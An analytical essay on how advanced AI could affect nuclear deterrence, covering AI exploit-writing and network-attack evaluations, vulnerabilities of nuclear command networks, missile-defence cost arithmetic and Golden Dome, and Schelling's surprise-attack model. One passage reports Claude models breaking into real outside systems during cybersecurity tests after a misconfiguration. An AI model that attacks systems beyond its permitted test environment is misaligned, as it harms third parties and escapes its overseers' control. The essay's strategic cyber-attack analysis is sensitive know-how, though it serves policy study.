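A cyberattack needs a flaw in the target's software and an exploit, a working method of using that flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave selected organisations access to it so they could secure their own software. In the Anthropic report *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called the model's ability to write exploits a step-change. They were most concerned that it could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

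The research group Epoch AI tested that claim against the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

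Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had become much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have searched much harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better.

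Most of the companies in the programme gave the model their own code to search, but an attacker would seldom have the code of a nuclear command network. Skill at writing exploits would help only after the attacker had learned enough about the network to know of a flaw. It would then shorten the time needed to turn that flaw into a working attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack. An attack on "The Last Ones", one of its simulated company networks, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes computers that control physical equipment.

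A newer version of the model did much better within weeks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. The institute had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend.

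Both simulated networks were easier targets than a real military network. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated their cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected a supposed simulation to the internet. These skills therefore carry over to live systems, though nuclear networks are probably among the best protected.

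More states and groups are likely to gain these cyber abilities. AISI found that models with freely downloadable weights trailed the leading models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025. It found that they had since narrowed the gap, but could not say whether they would match the leading models' more recent jumps. A state that finds an intruder in its systems during a crisis may soon have many possible culprits to consider.

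### From commercial software to nuclear command

An AI model that can take over a company's network would find a nuclear network harder to reach, because states isolate their most sensitive networks from the internet. Winter-Levy notes that these networks also use different frequencies and software, where they use digital technology at all. Old and custom-built equipment is also hard for an AI model to attack, because little about it is public and the model will have seen few examples in training.

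Redundancy helps most when the alternatives differ from one another. If an order can travel by eight independent routes, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each for as long as it needs, the attacker has a 43 per cent chance of blocking all eight. If two of the routes are old radio systems that the attacker has only a 10 per cent chance of blocking, the figure falls to about 0.5 per cent. But if all eight routes use a component with the same hidden flaw, a single exploit might block them all.

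The attacker also has to get into the network long before the attack and stay hidden. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that an update, new equipment or an alert technician cuts off its access, the chance that it still has access after two years is about 29 per cent. Testing that access increases the risk of discovery. Acton adds that sophisticated malware has to be tailored to its target and becomes useless once the victim finds it and repairs the flaw. An attacker that cannot rehearse on the real network would be risking its country's survival on software it had never used there.

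AI could ease part of this problem by replacing a lost exploit in hours instead of months, but it could not confirm that hidden software would work when needed. The victim can also use AI to search its own code, which it can access more easily than the attacker can.

Russian experts disagree about how vulnerable their country's nuclear command systems are to cyber attack. Acton cites three Russian specialists, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who wrote that these systems are isolated, highly protected and "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks". At about the same time, another influential Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats, because they might paralyse the entire command system. News reports that Russia has created cyber-defence units for its nuclear forces suggest its military takes the threat seriously.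 Chinese analysts also worry about intrusions into their country's network.

Isolating a network does not cut it off completely, because people still have to bring in equipment and updates. In 2024, pagers and walkie-talkies carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously. Someone had used the supply chain to hide explosives in them. Shaw and colleagues use this case to show how an attacker can reach a scattered organisation through the equipment it buys. A compromised component could enter a command network in the same way and affect several supposedly independent routes at once.

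The people who run nuclear forces are also easier to find and study than they used to be. On New Year's Day 2023 a Ukrainian missile strike killed 89 Russian soldiers, and the Russian government blamed them for using mobile phones that gave away their position. Missile crews and their families leave similar traces in phone records and commercial databases. An attacker could use AI to identify many of them and send each a convincing, personal message to deceive, threaten or distract them. States screen nuclear personnel for debts and disloyalty, but Shaw and colleagues argue that these checks were not designed for an enemy who can target thousands of staff individually.

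States are also replacing old command equipment with digital systems, which adds software that may have exploitable flaws. All this gives an attacker more ways in. It does not make a simultaneous shutdown much easier, because entering one part of a network is far easier than disabling every route at a chosen moment. But the most plausible way to affect many routes together is through a shared supplier.

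Spying on a command network may be more useful to an attacker than trying to disable it. If the network records where mobile launchers are, one successful intrusion could reveal positions that a huge constellation of radar satellites might miss. Acton notes that the intrusion might also track the launchers continuously, which satellites in low orbits cannot do. A spy can compare some of the stolen positions with photographs, but a saboteur has no way to check whether malware will work. To protect its launchers, a state can avoid recording their exact positions or leave false ones for an intruder to find.

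Leaders may also trust cyber tools too much. In wargames described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, published in the journal *International Organization*, overconfidence in cyber exploits encouraged players to attack the other side's nuclear forces. AI could add to that overconfidence if officials see a model break into hundreds of commercial networks and expect the same success against a nuclear network.

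### How a conventional attack can look like a nuclear one

Entanglement occurs when nuclear and conventional forces share bases, satellites, networks or delivery systems. The Carnegie Endowment, in a study with Russian and Chinese authors, also uses the term for non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems. Shared equipment is common. For example, Russia's Iskander launcher can fire nuclear or conventional missiles, and American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks.

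Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argued that this sharing could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one that neither side intended. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives four reasons why the danger has grown in relations between the United States and Russia or China:

- Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles threaten command systems more than they used to.
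- The American nuclear command network, and probably the Russian and Chinese ones, relies more on shared equipment.
- The United States cut spare capacity from its network after the Cold War to save money.
- All three states plan to attack an enemy's command systems in a conventional war.

Press calls a strike on equipment shared by nuclear and conventional forces an "incidental attack" when it is made for conventional reasons. He notes that almost every major American operation since 1991 has begun with strikes on radars, military communications and leaders. He warns that the same approach would threaten the nuclear command, control and communications of a nuclear-armed enemy. Even if the enemy separated its nuclear and conventional networks, American planners might misidentify a building, or kill an official who also had a part in nuclear decisions.

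Acton illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which the United States is the victim. During a conventional war in Europe, Russia fires non-nuclear missiles at NATO bases. American satellites detect the launches and alert the missile defences. To get more missiles through, Russian commanders use a cyberattack to cut off data from one of the satellites. AI might help them prepare the cyberattack faster, or make them more confident that it will work.

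American officers now see less of Russia, including its nuclear missile fields. They do not know at first whether the satellite has malfunctioned, and if they find malware, they need time to work out who wrote it and whether it can spread. Meanwhile, they have to tell the president what the loss might mean. Russia would also want to blind the satellite just before a nuclear attack, to weaken American missile defences. If officials conclude that Russia is preparing such an attack, the result is what Acton calls a "misinterpreted warning".

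The president could then put bombers and submarines on higher alert or threaten nuclear retaliation. American policy explicitly allows a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on these systems. Russian officers, who thought their action was fairly limited, would see the United States preparing its nuclear forces for no reason they could understand. Acton's argument requires only that the American government misread why the satellite stopped transmitting, not that it fear losing its nuclear weapons.

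How far the officials misread the attack on the satellite depends on what they already expect of Russia. Suppose they think that if Russia were about to launch a nuclear strike, there would be a 90 per cent chance of it attacking the satellite. The table shows how likely they should consider a nuclear strike after the satellite is attacked, if they had put the chance at 2 or 10 per cent before.

| Chance that Russia would attack the satellite for conventional reasons alone | Starting from 2% | Starting from 10% |
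|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38% | 77% |
| 10% | 16% | 50% |
| 30% | 6% | 25% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% |

Officials who think only a nuclear attacker would target satellites could become dangerously alarmed if they lost one. The loss would be very weak evidence of a coming nuclear attack to officials who regard satellites as ordinary targets in a conventional war. Acton therefore thinks the simplest remedy is to make armed forces aware that an enemy may have conventional reasons for such attacks. This would help less in a severe crisis, when officials already consider a nuclear attack likely.

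A cyberattack leaves more room for error than a missile strike. As Acton explains, a state that discovers an intruder may be unable to tell quickly whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, and even harmless spying shows that the network can be penetrated. Malware meant for a conventional network can also spread to a nuclear one, and a third country or a criminal group might have planted the malware that a state finds. AI could multiply such intrusions, but it could also help defenders analyse malware before a leader has to decide how to respond.

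Long-range hypersonic gliders, like AI-guided weapons, may make more satellites into targets. The gliders manoeuvre in flight at very high speed, and early-warning satellites are probably the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deploys conventional gliders, Russian and Chinese satellites that previously served only to warn of nuclear attack will gain a role in conventional war, and American commanders will have a reason to disable them.

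China could become particularly sensitive to such attacks. If it comes to rely on launch on warning, as it appears to be preparing to do, losing a satellite would threaten its ability to fire its silo missiles in time. Press also worries about states that plan to use a few nuclear weapons to halt a conventional war they are losing, and he includes Russia, Pakistan and North Korea among them. Limited nuclear use requires leaders to follow the battle, choose new targets and negotiate afterwards, while retaliating against a list of cities takes only a simple order. Even slight damage to these states' communications might therefore push their leaders to act early.

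In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases and damaged part of Russia's nuclear force, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This offers some reassurance, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to see the raid as the start of a disarming strike. They would have had a reason if the United States had carried out the same raid.

### Bases, power, cables and supplies

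The Ukrainian raid also showed that distance protects bases less than it once did. Drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby struck five airbases, one about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. A similar attack could reach submarines in port or launchers in unprotected garrisons. Greater autonomy would let drones keep flying towards their targets when defenders jam their radio links, and would let a small team use more drones at once. The drones still could not damage submarines at sea or missiles in silos, and the attackers would have to smuggle them close to every base without being caught.

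A power cut is unlikely to stop a nuclear order, because important command sites have their own generators. It would do more harm to the railways, ports and telephone networks that conventional forces depend on, and in a crisis leaders might take it for the start of a larger attack. Hackers already try to cause power cuts without any known help from AI. According to the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden in 2025. The "Cooling Tower" result suggests that AI is becoming useful for such attacks, at least where nobody is defending the system.

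Undersea cables carry most data between continents. Governments can send short nuclear orders by radio or satellite if cables fail, so cutting the cables would mainly slow military planning and consultation between allies. Cables to seabed sensors matter more directly to deterrence. A navy that lost the sensors near its submarine base might fail to notice an enemy submarine following one of its missile submarines out to sea.

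Attacks on supplies can make nuclear threats more likely by making a conventional defence harder. NATO keeps limited forces in the Baltic states and plans to reinforce them quickly if Russia attacks. Acton expects that the United States would strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to give those reinforcements time to arrive. If cyberattacks on ports, railways or shipping software delayed them by another week, American commanders would have more reason to make those strikes, which would increase the chance of hitting something that Russia also uses to control its nuclear weapons.

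## Missile defence and a large lead in military research

If a missile survives a first strike and its crew gets an order to fire, it must then get past the attacker's missile defences. No country can stop a full nuclear attack by Russia or the United States. But a state that struck first would face only the missiles its strike had missed, and a few missiles are much easier to stop than hundreds.

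Cost has limited missile defence so far, because interceptors are far more expensive than the missiles they have to stop. Some writers think a state with a large lead in AI could change that by automating the engineering that makes weapons expensive. Company accounts suggest that this would cut the cost of aerospace hardware by a factor of two or three, and that larger savings would require AI to transform factories and suppliers too. The state would then need years to put its interceptors into orbit, where rivals could count them.

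### Stopping what a first strike missed

Damage limitation means reducing the harm a country would suffer in a nuclear war. It can do this by destroying enemy weapons before launch, intercepting missiles in flight or sheltering its people. A defence can therefore be useful for damage limitation even if it would fail badly against a full attack.

The existing American system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. In his longer blog post, Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. If operators fire four at each warhead, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96 per cent. At that rate, the interceptors run out after eleven warheads. Russia has about 1,800 warheads deployed, so the system would hardly matter in a full attack. If a first strike had left Russia with only eleven, the interceptors would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all.

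This assumes the four shots fail independently, but a decoy that fools one interceptor would probably fool the other three. A single surviving submarine could also carry several times eleven warheads.

Even a small defence can therefore alarm a large nuclear power. Kent and Thaler thought that competing nationwide defences generally erode first-strike stability, but that defences below some level might stop accidental launches and attacks by third countries without threatening either superpower's ability to retaliate. The first phase of the American plans of the time seemed to them to exceed that level.

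### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each unit of the other side's spending. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. The ratio is 10 to 1, which makes missile defence uneconomic. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be 1 to 10, and building interceptors would make sense.

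The interceptor's price falls a hundredfold in this example, but Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut costs only about tenfold. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, and the two sides would break even.

The example also assumes one shot per missile. Suppose each missile releases ten objects, some of them warheads and the rest convincing decoys, and the defence fires four interceptors at each one. Even at $100,000 apiece, the 40 interceptors cost $4 million for every $1 million missile.

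If a first strike would destroy 95 per cent of the victim's missiles, the victim has to build twenty more, at $20 million in total, so that one more survives. The attacker can stop that one for $4 million, so the ratio favours the attacker, leaving aside the cost of the strike itself. The victim would do better to protect the missiles it has. If half of them would survive a strike, each additional surviving missile costs $2 million, and the ratio favours the victim again.

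### Decoys and the phases of flight

Of the three phases of a long-range missile's flight, the midcourse phase gives interceptors the most time, because the warheads coast through space for about twenty minutes. But in a vacuum, a light balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defence may waste interceptors on decoys. Machine learning could help to tell decoys from warheads. Pimpale also suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light decoy slightly off course but not a warhead.

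In the terminal phase, air slows the decoys, which lets the defence tell them from the warheads. The defence then has less than thirty seconds to intercept the warheads, and each battery can protect only a small area.

During the boost phase, while its engines are still burning, a missile is a single bright target that has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But it is usually over its owner's territory, out of reach of interceptors on the ground, which is the reason for putting interceptors in orbit. Those interceptors keep moving around the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far away to reach the missile.

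### How many interceptors would have to be in orbit

For the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in September 2026, Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated how large such a constellation would have to be. They used a method that two supporters of space-based defence, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, published in 1990. In simplified form:

interceptors needed = missiles launched together × (area the orbits cover / area one interceptor can reach)

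An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time it has to fly. That time is how long the missile burns, minus the delay while the system detects the launch and releases the interceptor. Stein and colleagues consider delays of 15, 30 and 45 seconds and speeds of 4, 6 and 8 kilometres a second. They think 4 kilometres a second is the most feasible speed.

Suppose North Korea launched four missiles that burn for 100 seconds, which may be faster than it can achieve today. After a 30-second delay, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres a second would have 70 seconds to reach a missile while it was still burning. It could travel 280 kilometres in that time, so it could cover an area of about 246,000 square kilometres. The interceptors' orbits cover about 347 million square kilometres, so only about one interceptor in 1,400 would be close enough. Stopping all four missiles would therefore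 take about 5,600 interceptors.

The table applies the same formula to China's silo field at Hami, which has 110 silos.

| Missiles to stop | Burn time | Interceptor speed and delay | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 190 seconds | 4 km/s, 30 seconds | about 29,000 |
| 110 | 190 seconds | 8 km/s, 15 seconds | about 6,100 |
| 110 | 100 seconds | 4 km/s, 30 seconds | about 154,000 |
| 6 left after a first strike | 190 seconds | 4 km/s, 30 seconds | about 1,600 |

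These results fall within the ranges that Stein and colleagues give. They leave out the width of the silo field, which would change them only slightly. They are based on one shot at each missile, so allowing a second shot in case of a miss would double every number. Starlink, the largest constellation in orbit, has about 10,500 satellites. A full defence against Hami would need several times that many under realistic assumptions, while a defence against six survivors would need far fewer.

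Russia's heavy Sarmat missile is easier for interceptors to reach because it probably burns for about 245 seconds and then takes perhaps another 100 to release its warheads. But an interceptor that arrives near the end of that period destroys only the last warheads, because most have already been released.

AI could shorten the delay. Cutting it from 45 to 15 seconds would reduce the constellation needed by about a third against a missile that burns for 190 seconds, and by more than half against one that burns for 100. It would also leave almost no time for a human to decide. Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

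The other side can undo that gain by making its missiles burn their fuel faster. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only 5 per cent heavier. A state could also launch cheap unarmed missiles to use up interceptors, or give each warhead its own small engine so that one hit no longer destroys them all.

It could also attack the satellites. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated a cost ratio of about 40 to 1 in favour of small ground-launched weapons against undefended interceptors in orbit, though the weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive. Russia has already deployed lasers to dazzle the satellites that watch its mobile launchers. Faster-burning missiles do not threaten satellites in peacetime, but lasers and weapons stationed in orbit would add a new source of danger in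 a crisis.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme, began in January 2025, when Donald Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower priority, which was defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, will link existing defences. The second, due in 2035, depends on lasers and other technology still in development.

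The space-based interceptors are at an early stage. In August Guetlein announced that twelve contractors had passed ground tests, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome-style missile shield could cost up to $1.2T over 20 years* reports that he has told Congress he will not put the interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

Guetlein puts the cost of the programme at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The two figures are probably for different systems, because the Pentagon has not shown the CBO its plans.

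Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that, for the larger estimate, the CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, enough to engage about ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. Each satellite would last five years, so the Pentagon would have to buy the constellation four times in twenty years. That would cost about $690 billion, most of the $743 billion the CBO allows for the orbital layer. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm the whole system.

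Funding for Golden Dome is uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the programme's deputy director says all of it is under contract. For 2027, the Pentagon requested most of the programme's money as a one-off payment of $17.1 billion. In November 2026, Senate appropriators called this approach a threat to the programme and proposed about $9.8 billion in the regular budget instead, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Pentagon still aims to have a first working version by the summer of 2028.

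Guetlein's narrower aim may not reassure Moscow or Beijing. A shield that can stop ten North Korean missiles might also stop ten Chinese ones, which is about as many as might survive a fairly successful first strike.

### Weapons that avoid the shield

A state can also retaliate with weapons that a defence against ballistic missiles would not stop, such as cruise missiles and stealth bombers, which fly through the atmosphere. Russia is developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with theoretically unlimited range, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to explode off a coast. A desperate government might smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country beforehand.

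Pimpale thinks most of these weapons would matter little after a first strike. Bombers need airfields, and few would be left. He also doubts that the Poseidon torpedo works. Hypersonic gliders are launched on ordinary rockets, so interceptors in orbit could still hit them during the boost phase. The gliders are also heavy, so a Sarmat missile can carry only three of them, compared with sixteen ordinary warheads.

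This makes sense for a surprise attack on today's forces. It is less convincing over the years it would take to build a large missile shield, because a rival that expected the shield could shift its spending towards weapons the shield could not stop.

### The argument from cheap engineering

Pimpale's case rests on more than missile defence. In his June 2026 article he lists six things a successful disarming strike requires. The attacker must prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever is left, and overcome the moral taboo on using nuclear weapons. He argues that cost, not physics, has kept these out of reach together:

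1. By the mid-2030s, AI will do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing military hardware.
2. That work accounts for so much of the price that costs will fall about tenfold.
3. The leading state will use the savings to build radar satellites, underwater drones, accurate missiles and tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors, all within a few years.
4. Its rival will lack comparable AI, so the rival's costs will stay high and its countermeasures will come too late.
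5. The leading state will then be able to disarm its rival, or to get its way by threatening to.

On the taboo, he estimates in his longer post that a 0.3-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo if it landed within 10 to 15 metres. He expects that deaths would then fall from millions to tens of thousands, though this would not reduce the fear of retaliation.

### Would automated engineering make weapons ten times cheaper?

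AI already does a lot of programming. In his longer post, Pimpale expected models to complete multi-day software tasks on their own in the early 2030s. By late 2026, they often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's models have also made discoveries in mathematics and physics. Pimpale admits that AI is much less advanced in electrical and mechanical engineering, but he expects those fields to follow because AI's abilities have grown at similar rates across many kinds of task.

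That forecast is reasonable for design work, with almost ten years left. The evidence about speed is weaker. A computer can check a program or a mathematical proof quickly, but engineers have to build and fire a rocket motor to find out whether it works.

Even complete automation of design would not cut costs tenfold. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales take 21–22 per cent, and making and launching the products takes the remaining 31–51 per cent. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require removing 68–80 per cent of the cost of making and launching.

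Some of that cost is also office work, because suppliers' prices include their own engineering. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, a device that determines which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand dollars. Most of the rest covers design and testing, spread over few sales.

Automated engineering saves the most per weapon when a state buys small numbers, because each weapon then carries a larger share of the development costs. If development cost $10 billion, it would add $227 million to the price of each of 44 interceptors but only $100,000 to each of 100,000. For a huge constellation, materials, assembly and launch matter more than development.

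Pimpale's estimate for ground-based interceptors has a similar limit. He expects AI and better management to cut the price of an interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. Each silo costs another $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, and he doubts that AI would lower that cost much. The total would fall from $91 million to about $24 million, a little less than fourfold, though it would fall further if several interceptors shared a silo.

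He estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion. Half of this is for the interceptors themselves, at $100,000 each, and half is for launching them at $100 a kilogram, which assumes that SpaceX's Starship rocket becomes fully reusable. At the current price of a Falcon 9 launch, about $4,200 a kilogram, putting them into orbit would cost $420 billion, so the forecast depends as much on cheap rockets as on AI. Stein and colleagues use $1.3 million per interceptor and call even that the extreme low end. At that price, the interceptors would cost $130 billion before launch costs.

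### Testing, production and secrecy

Pimpale says that the pace of experiments would eventually limit how much even infinitely capable AI could speed up research. For example, if a programme spends four years on design and six on testing and production, AI that made design instantaneous would shorten it from ten years to six. He also considers mass production the main technical uncertainty, because factory workers have much of the necessary knowledge and it is not in documents that a model could learn from. He allows three to five years for construction.

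Putting 100,000 interceptors of one tonne each into orbit would take about 5,700 Falcon 9 launches, or more than three a day for five years. If the interceptors lasted as long as Starlink satellites, about a fifth would need replacing every year, so launches would have to continue at the same rate. Larger rockets would reduce the number of launches, but not enough to hide the deployment.

Pimpale suggests that a state might hide other parts of the plan, for instance by disguising nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty. But he accepts that nobody could disguise the interceptors and describes them as better suited to open intimidation than to a surprise attack.

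Pimpale thinks an openly superior state might not need to attack, because a rival with no chance of retaliating might give in. But that rival would have had years to look for ways to retaliate, which he notes is usually much easier than building a defence. He still expects the state with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than its rival can invent the next. This is plausible when the answer is new software, but when it is another thousand satellites, the speed of the response depends on factories and launch pads.

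### Rivals with and without their own AI

The cost-exchange ratio moves in the leader's favour only if its rival's costs stay high. If AI made both sides' weapons ten times cheaper, a $10 million interceptor would cost $1 million and a $1 million missile would cost $100,000, so the ratio would still be 10 to 1. Pimpale estimates the current American lead over China at seven months and says the lead could easily reverse. If China gained the same engineering tools seven months later, it would have them for most of the three to five years that construction takes.

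*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay about much more powerful AI, generalises this point. It argues that a nuclear deterrent gives a country time to improve its second strike, which in turn gives it more time, but only if the country has enough AI of its own to keep up. Otherwise, the deterrent merely delays defeat. The essay reaches a separate conclusion for each kind of rival the United States might face.

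It concludes that the United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent, even though China has fewer warheads than Russia. China could use its own AI to automate its industry, develop new weapons and advise its leaders. To deter an attack, it would only have to keep the United States unsure that a first strike would work, which would not require matching every American advance.

Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that the United States will outgrow Russia rather than disarm it. American and Chinese industry would expand until Russia's only influence was its nuclear threats, and the country might then collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. This is a weak argument about deterrence, because Moscow kept a large nuclear force after the Soviet collapse, through years of economic crisis. China could also supply Russia with models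 and computing power, as the essay concedes.

According to the essay, smaller nuclear powers are much easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and less varied forces, and depend more on trade. Missile defence is consistent with this, since a constellation that could never stop China's missiles might stop the few that North Korea had left after an attack. The claim applies less well to Britain and France, which have submarines at sea and, as American allies, might get advanced AI from the United States, though they would then depend on it.

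Pimpale says a state that falls behind could build more weapons, seek a treaty or try to sabotage the leader's AI programme. Building more weapons is the obvious first step, but he thinks it would work only for a while, because each new silo could cost the lagging state more to build than it would cost the leader to defeat. His own figures give reason to doubt this, since he expects AI to do little to reduce construction costs for either side.

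### Gradual and sudden leads

A lead is gradual if the rival can respond to each advance before the next one arrives, and sudden if several advances arrive before it can respond to the first. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the 1950s as an example. Intercontinental missiles developed slowly enough for both superpowers to protect their forces. If the United States had already had a complete missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers to deliver its weapons, it might have been strongly tempted to strike.

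How long a rival is vulnerable depends on the warning it gets:

vulnerable period = time needed to respond − warning time

If a state takes four years to build a constellation and its rival notices after one, the rival has three years to respond. Pimpale estimates that a state could hide its mobile launchers under tunnels of mesh and fabric within weeks or months, so a rival that relied on launchers would have time to spare. A rival whose only answer was a new class of submarine that took ten years to build would be vulnerable for seven years.

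Better software can arrive without warning, so a sudden lead is most dangerous to a state with so few weapons that the leader could destroy them with forces it already has. Against Russia or China, the leader would also need the interceptors, and even with better AI it would still have to carry out thousands of launches.

Pimpale describes how a small lead in AI could grow quickly. A country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster. Researchers now spread ideas when they move between companies, but governments might stop them from moving. A seven-month lead could then become several years. Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme, suggests that such a lead might turn into weapons slowly. The United States has the better AI today, but the programme is not expected to be finished until 2035.

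## Fear of being disarmed: alert postures, automation and machine advice

A government that thinks a rival's AI may soon be able to find its nuclear launchers has reason to change how it handles its weapons now, whether or not the AI works. It can send launchers into the field early, prepare to launch on warning, let junior commanders fire, build more weapons or attack the rival's AI programme. Most of these steps make retaliation more certain, but they also increase the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

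A frightened government may also let AI warn of an attack, advise its leaders or even launch its missiles.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. Schelling (1980) gives a fuller version, using the example of a householder who finds a burglar downstairs. Both are armed, and neither wants to shoot. But each might shoot for fear that the other will, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

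Suppose first that both players calculate coolly. Each scores 1 if neither attacks, h for surprising an opponent who holds fire, −h for being surprised, and 0 if both attack at once. There is also a known chance, P, that the opponent will attack when it should not, through madness, accident or a misjudgement. Holding fire is then worth (1 − P) − Ph on average, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Holding fire is better if:

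P < 1 − h

Schelling sets h at 0.5, so the limit for P is 50 per cent. If P is 20 per cent for both players, each takes this into account, sees that the other has done the same, and does not attack. Their fears do not compound. If P is 60 per cent for one player, the other attacks to forestall it, the first foresees this, and both attack.

AI could change h. If it makes a surprise attack more effective, or leaders merely think it does, h rises and the limit falls. When h is 0.9, the players can tolerate only a 10 per cent chance of an unprovoked attack. A long crisis also makes the limit easier to reach. If the chance is 2 per cent a day, the cumulative chance is 9.6 per cent over five days and 11.4 per cent over six, so a player who expected six more days of crisis would attack at once. These scores assume that a surprise attack brings something like victory. Against a rival that is sure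 to retaliate, attacking would score far below zero, and a small chance of error would not justify it.

Schelling finds that mutual fear spirals only when the players act from nerves instead of calculation. Suppose each player's chance of shooting is 2 per cent plus half the chance it sees in the other. The chance rises from 2 per cent to 3, then 3.5, and settles at 4. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, it settles at 20 per cent. If each adds all of it, the chance keeps rising until somebody shoots. Governments in a crisis probably act partly from calculation and partly from nerves.

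Schelling concludes that a player can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the other, or by paying for the other's alarm system. He compares the players to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### One crisis, day by day

In this hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a standoff over an island. A has the better AI, and its officials have boasted that it can find mobile launchers. The boast is false, but B cannot check it. B has 100 launchers in ten garrisons, a field of missile silos and no submarines at sea.

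On the first day, B sends its launchers into the countryside. This does more for deterrence than anything else B could do, because launchers are much harder to destroy on the road than in their garrisons. Dispersal adds some risk of accidents, because crews are driving armed missiles around. The greater danger is that A sees the launchers leaving their bases on satellite images and mistakenly concludes that B is preparing to attack, since B would also disperse them before an attack.

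On the second day, A puts its bombers on alert and moves missile-defence ships towards B's coast. A's officers consider this a precaution, but B's officers know that missile defence is most useful to the side that strikes first.

On the third day, B prepares to launch its silo missiles on warning. This restores some deterrence, because A can no longer count on destroying them in the ground. But B's leader would now have only minutes to decide and could not call a missile back. Launch on warning therefore raises the risk of error more directly than dispersal does. Schelling's 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* argued for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. Unlike its silos, B's hidden launchers meet that standard.

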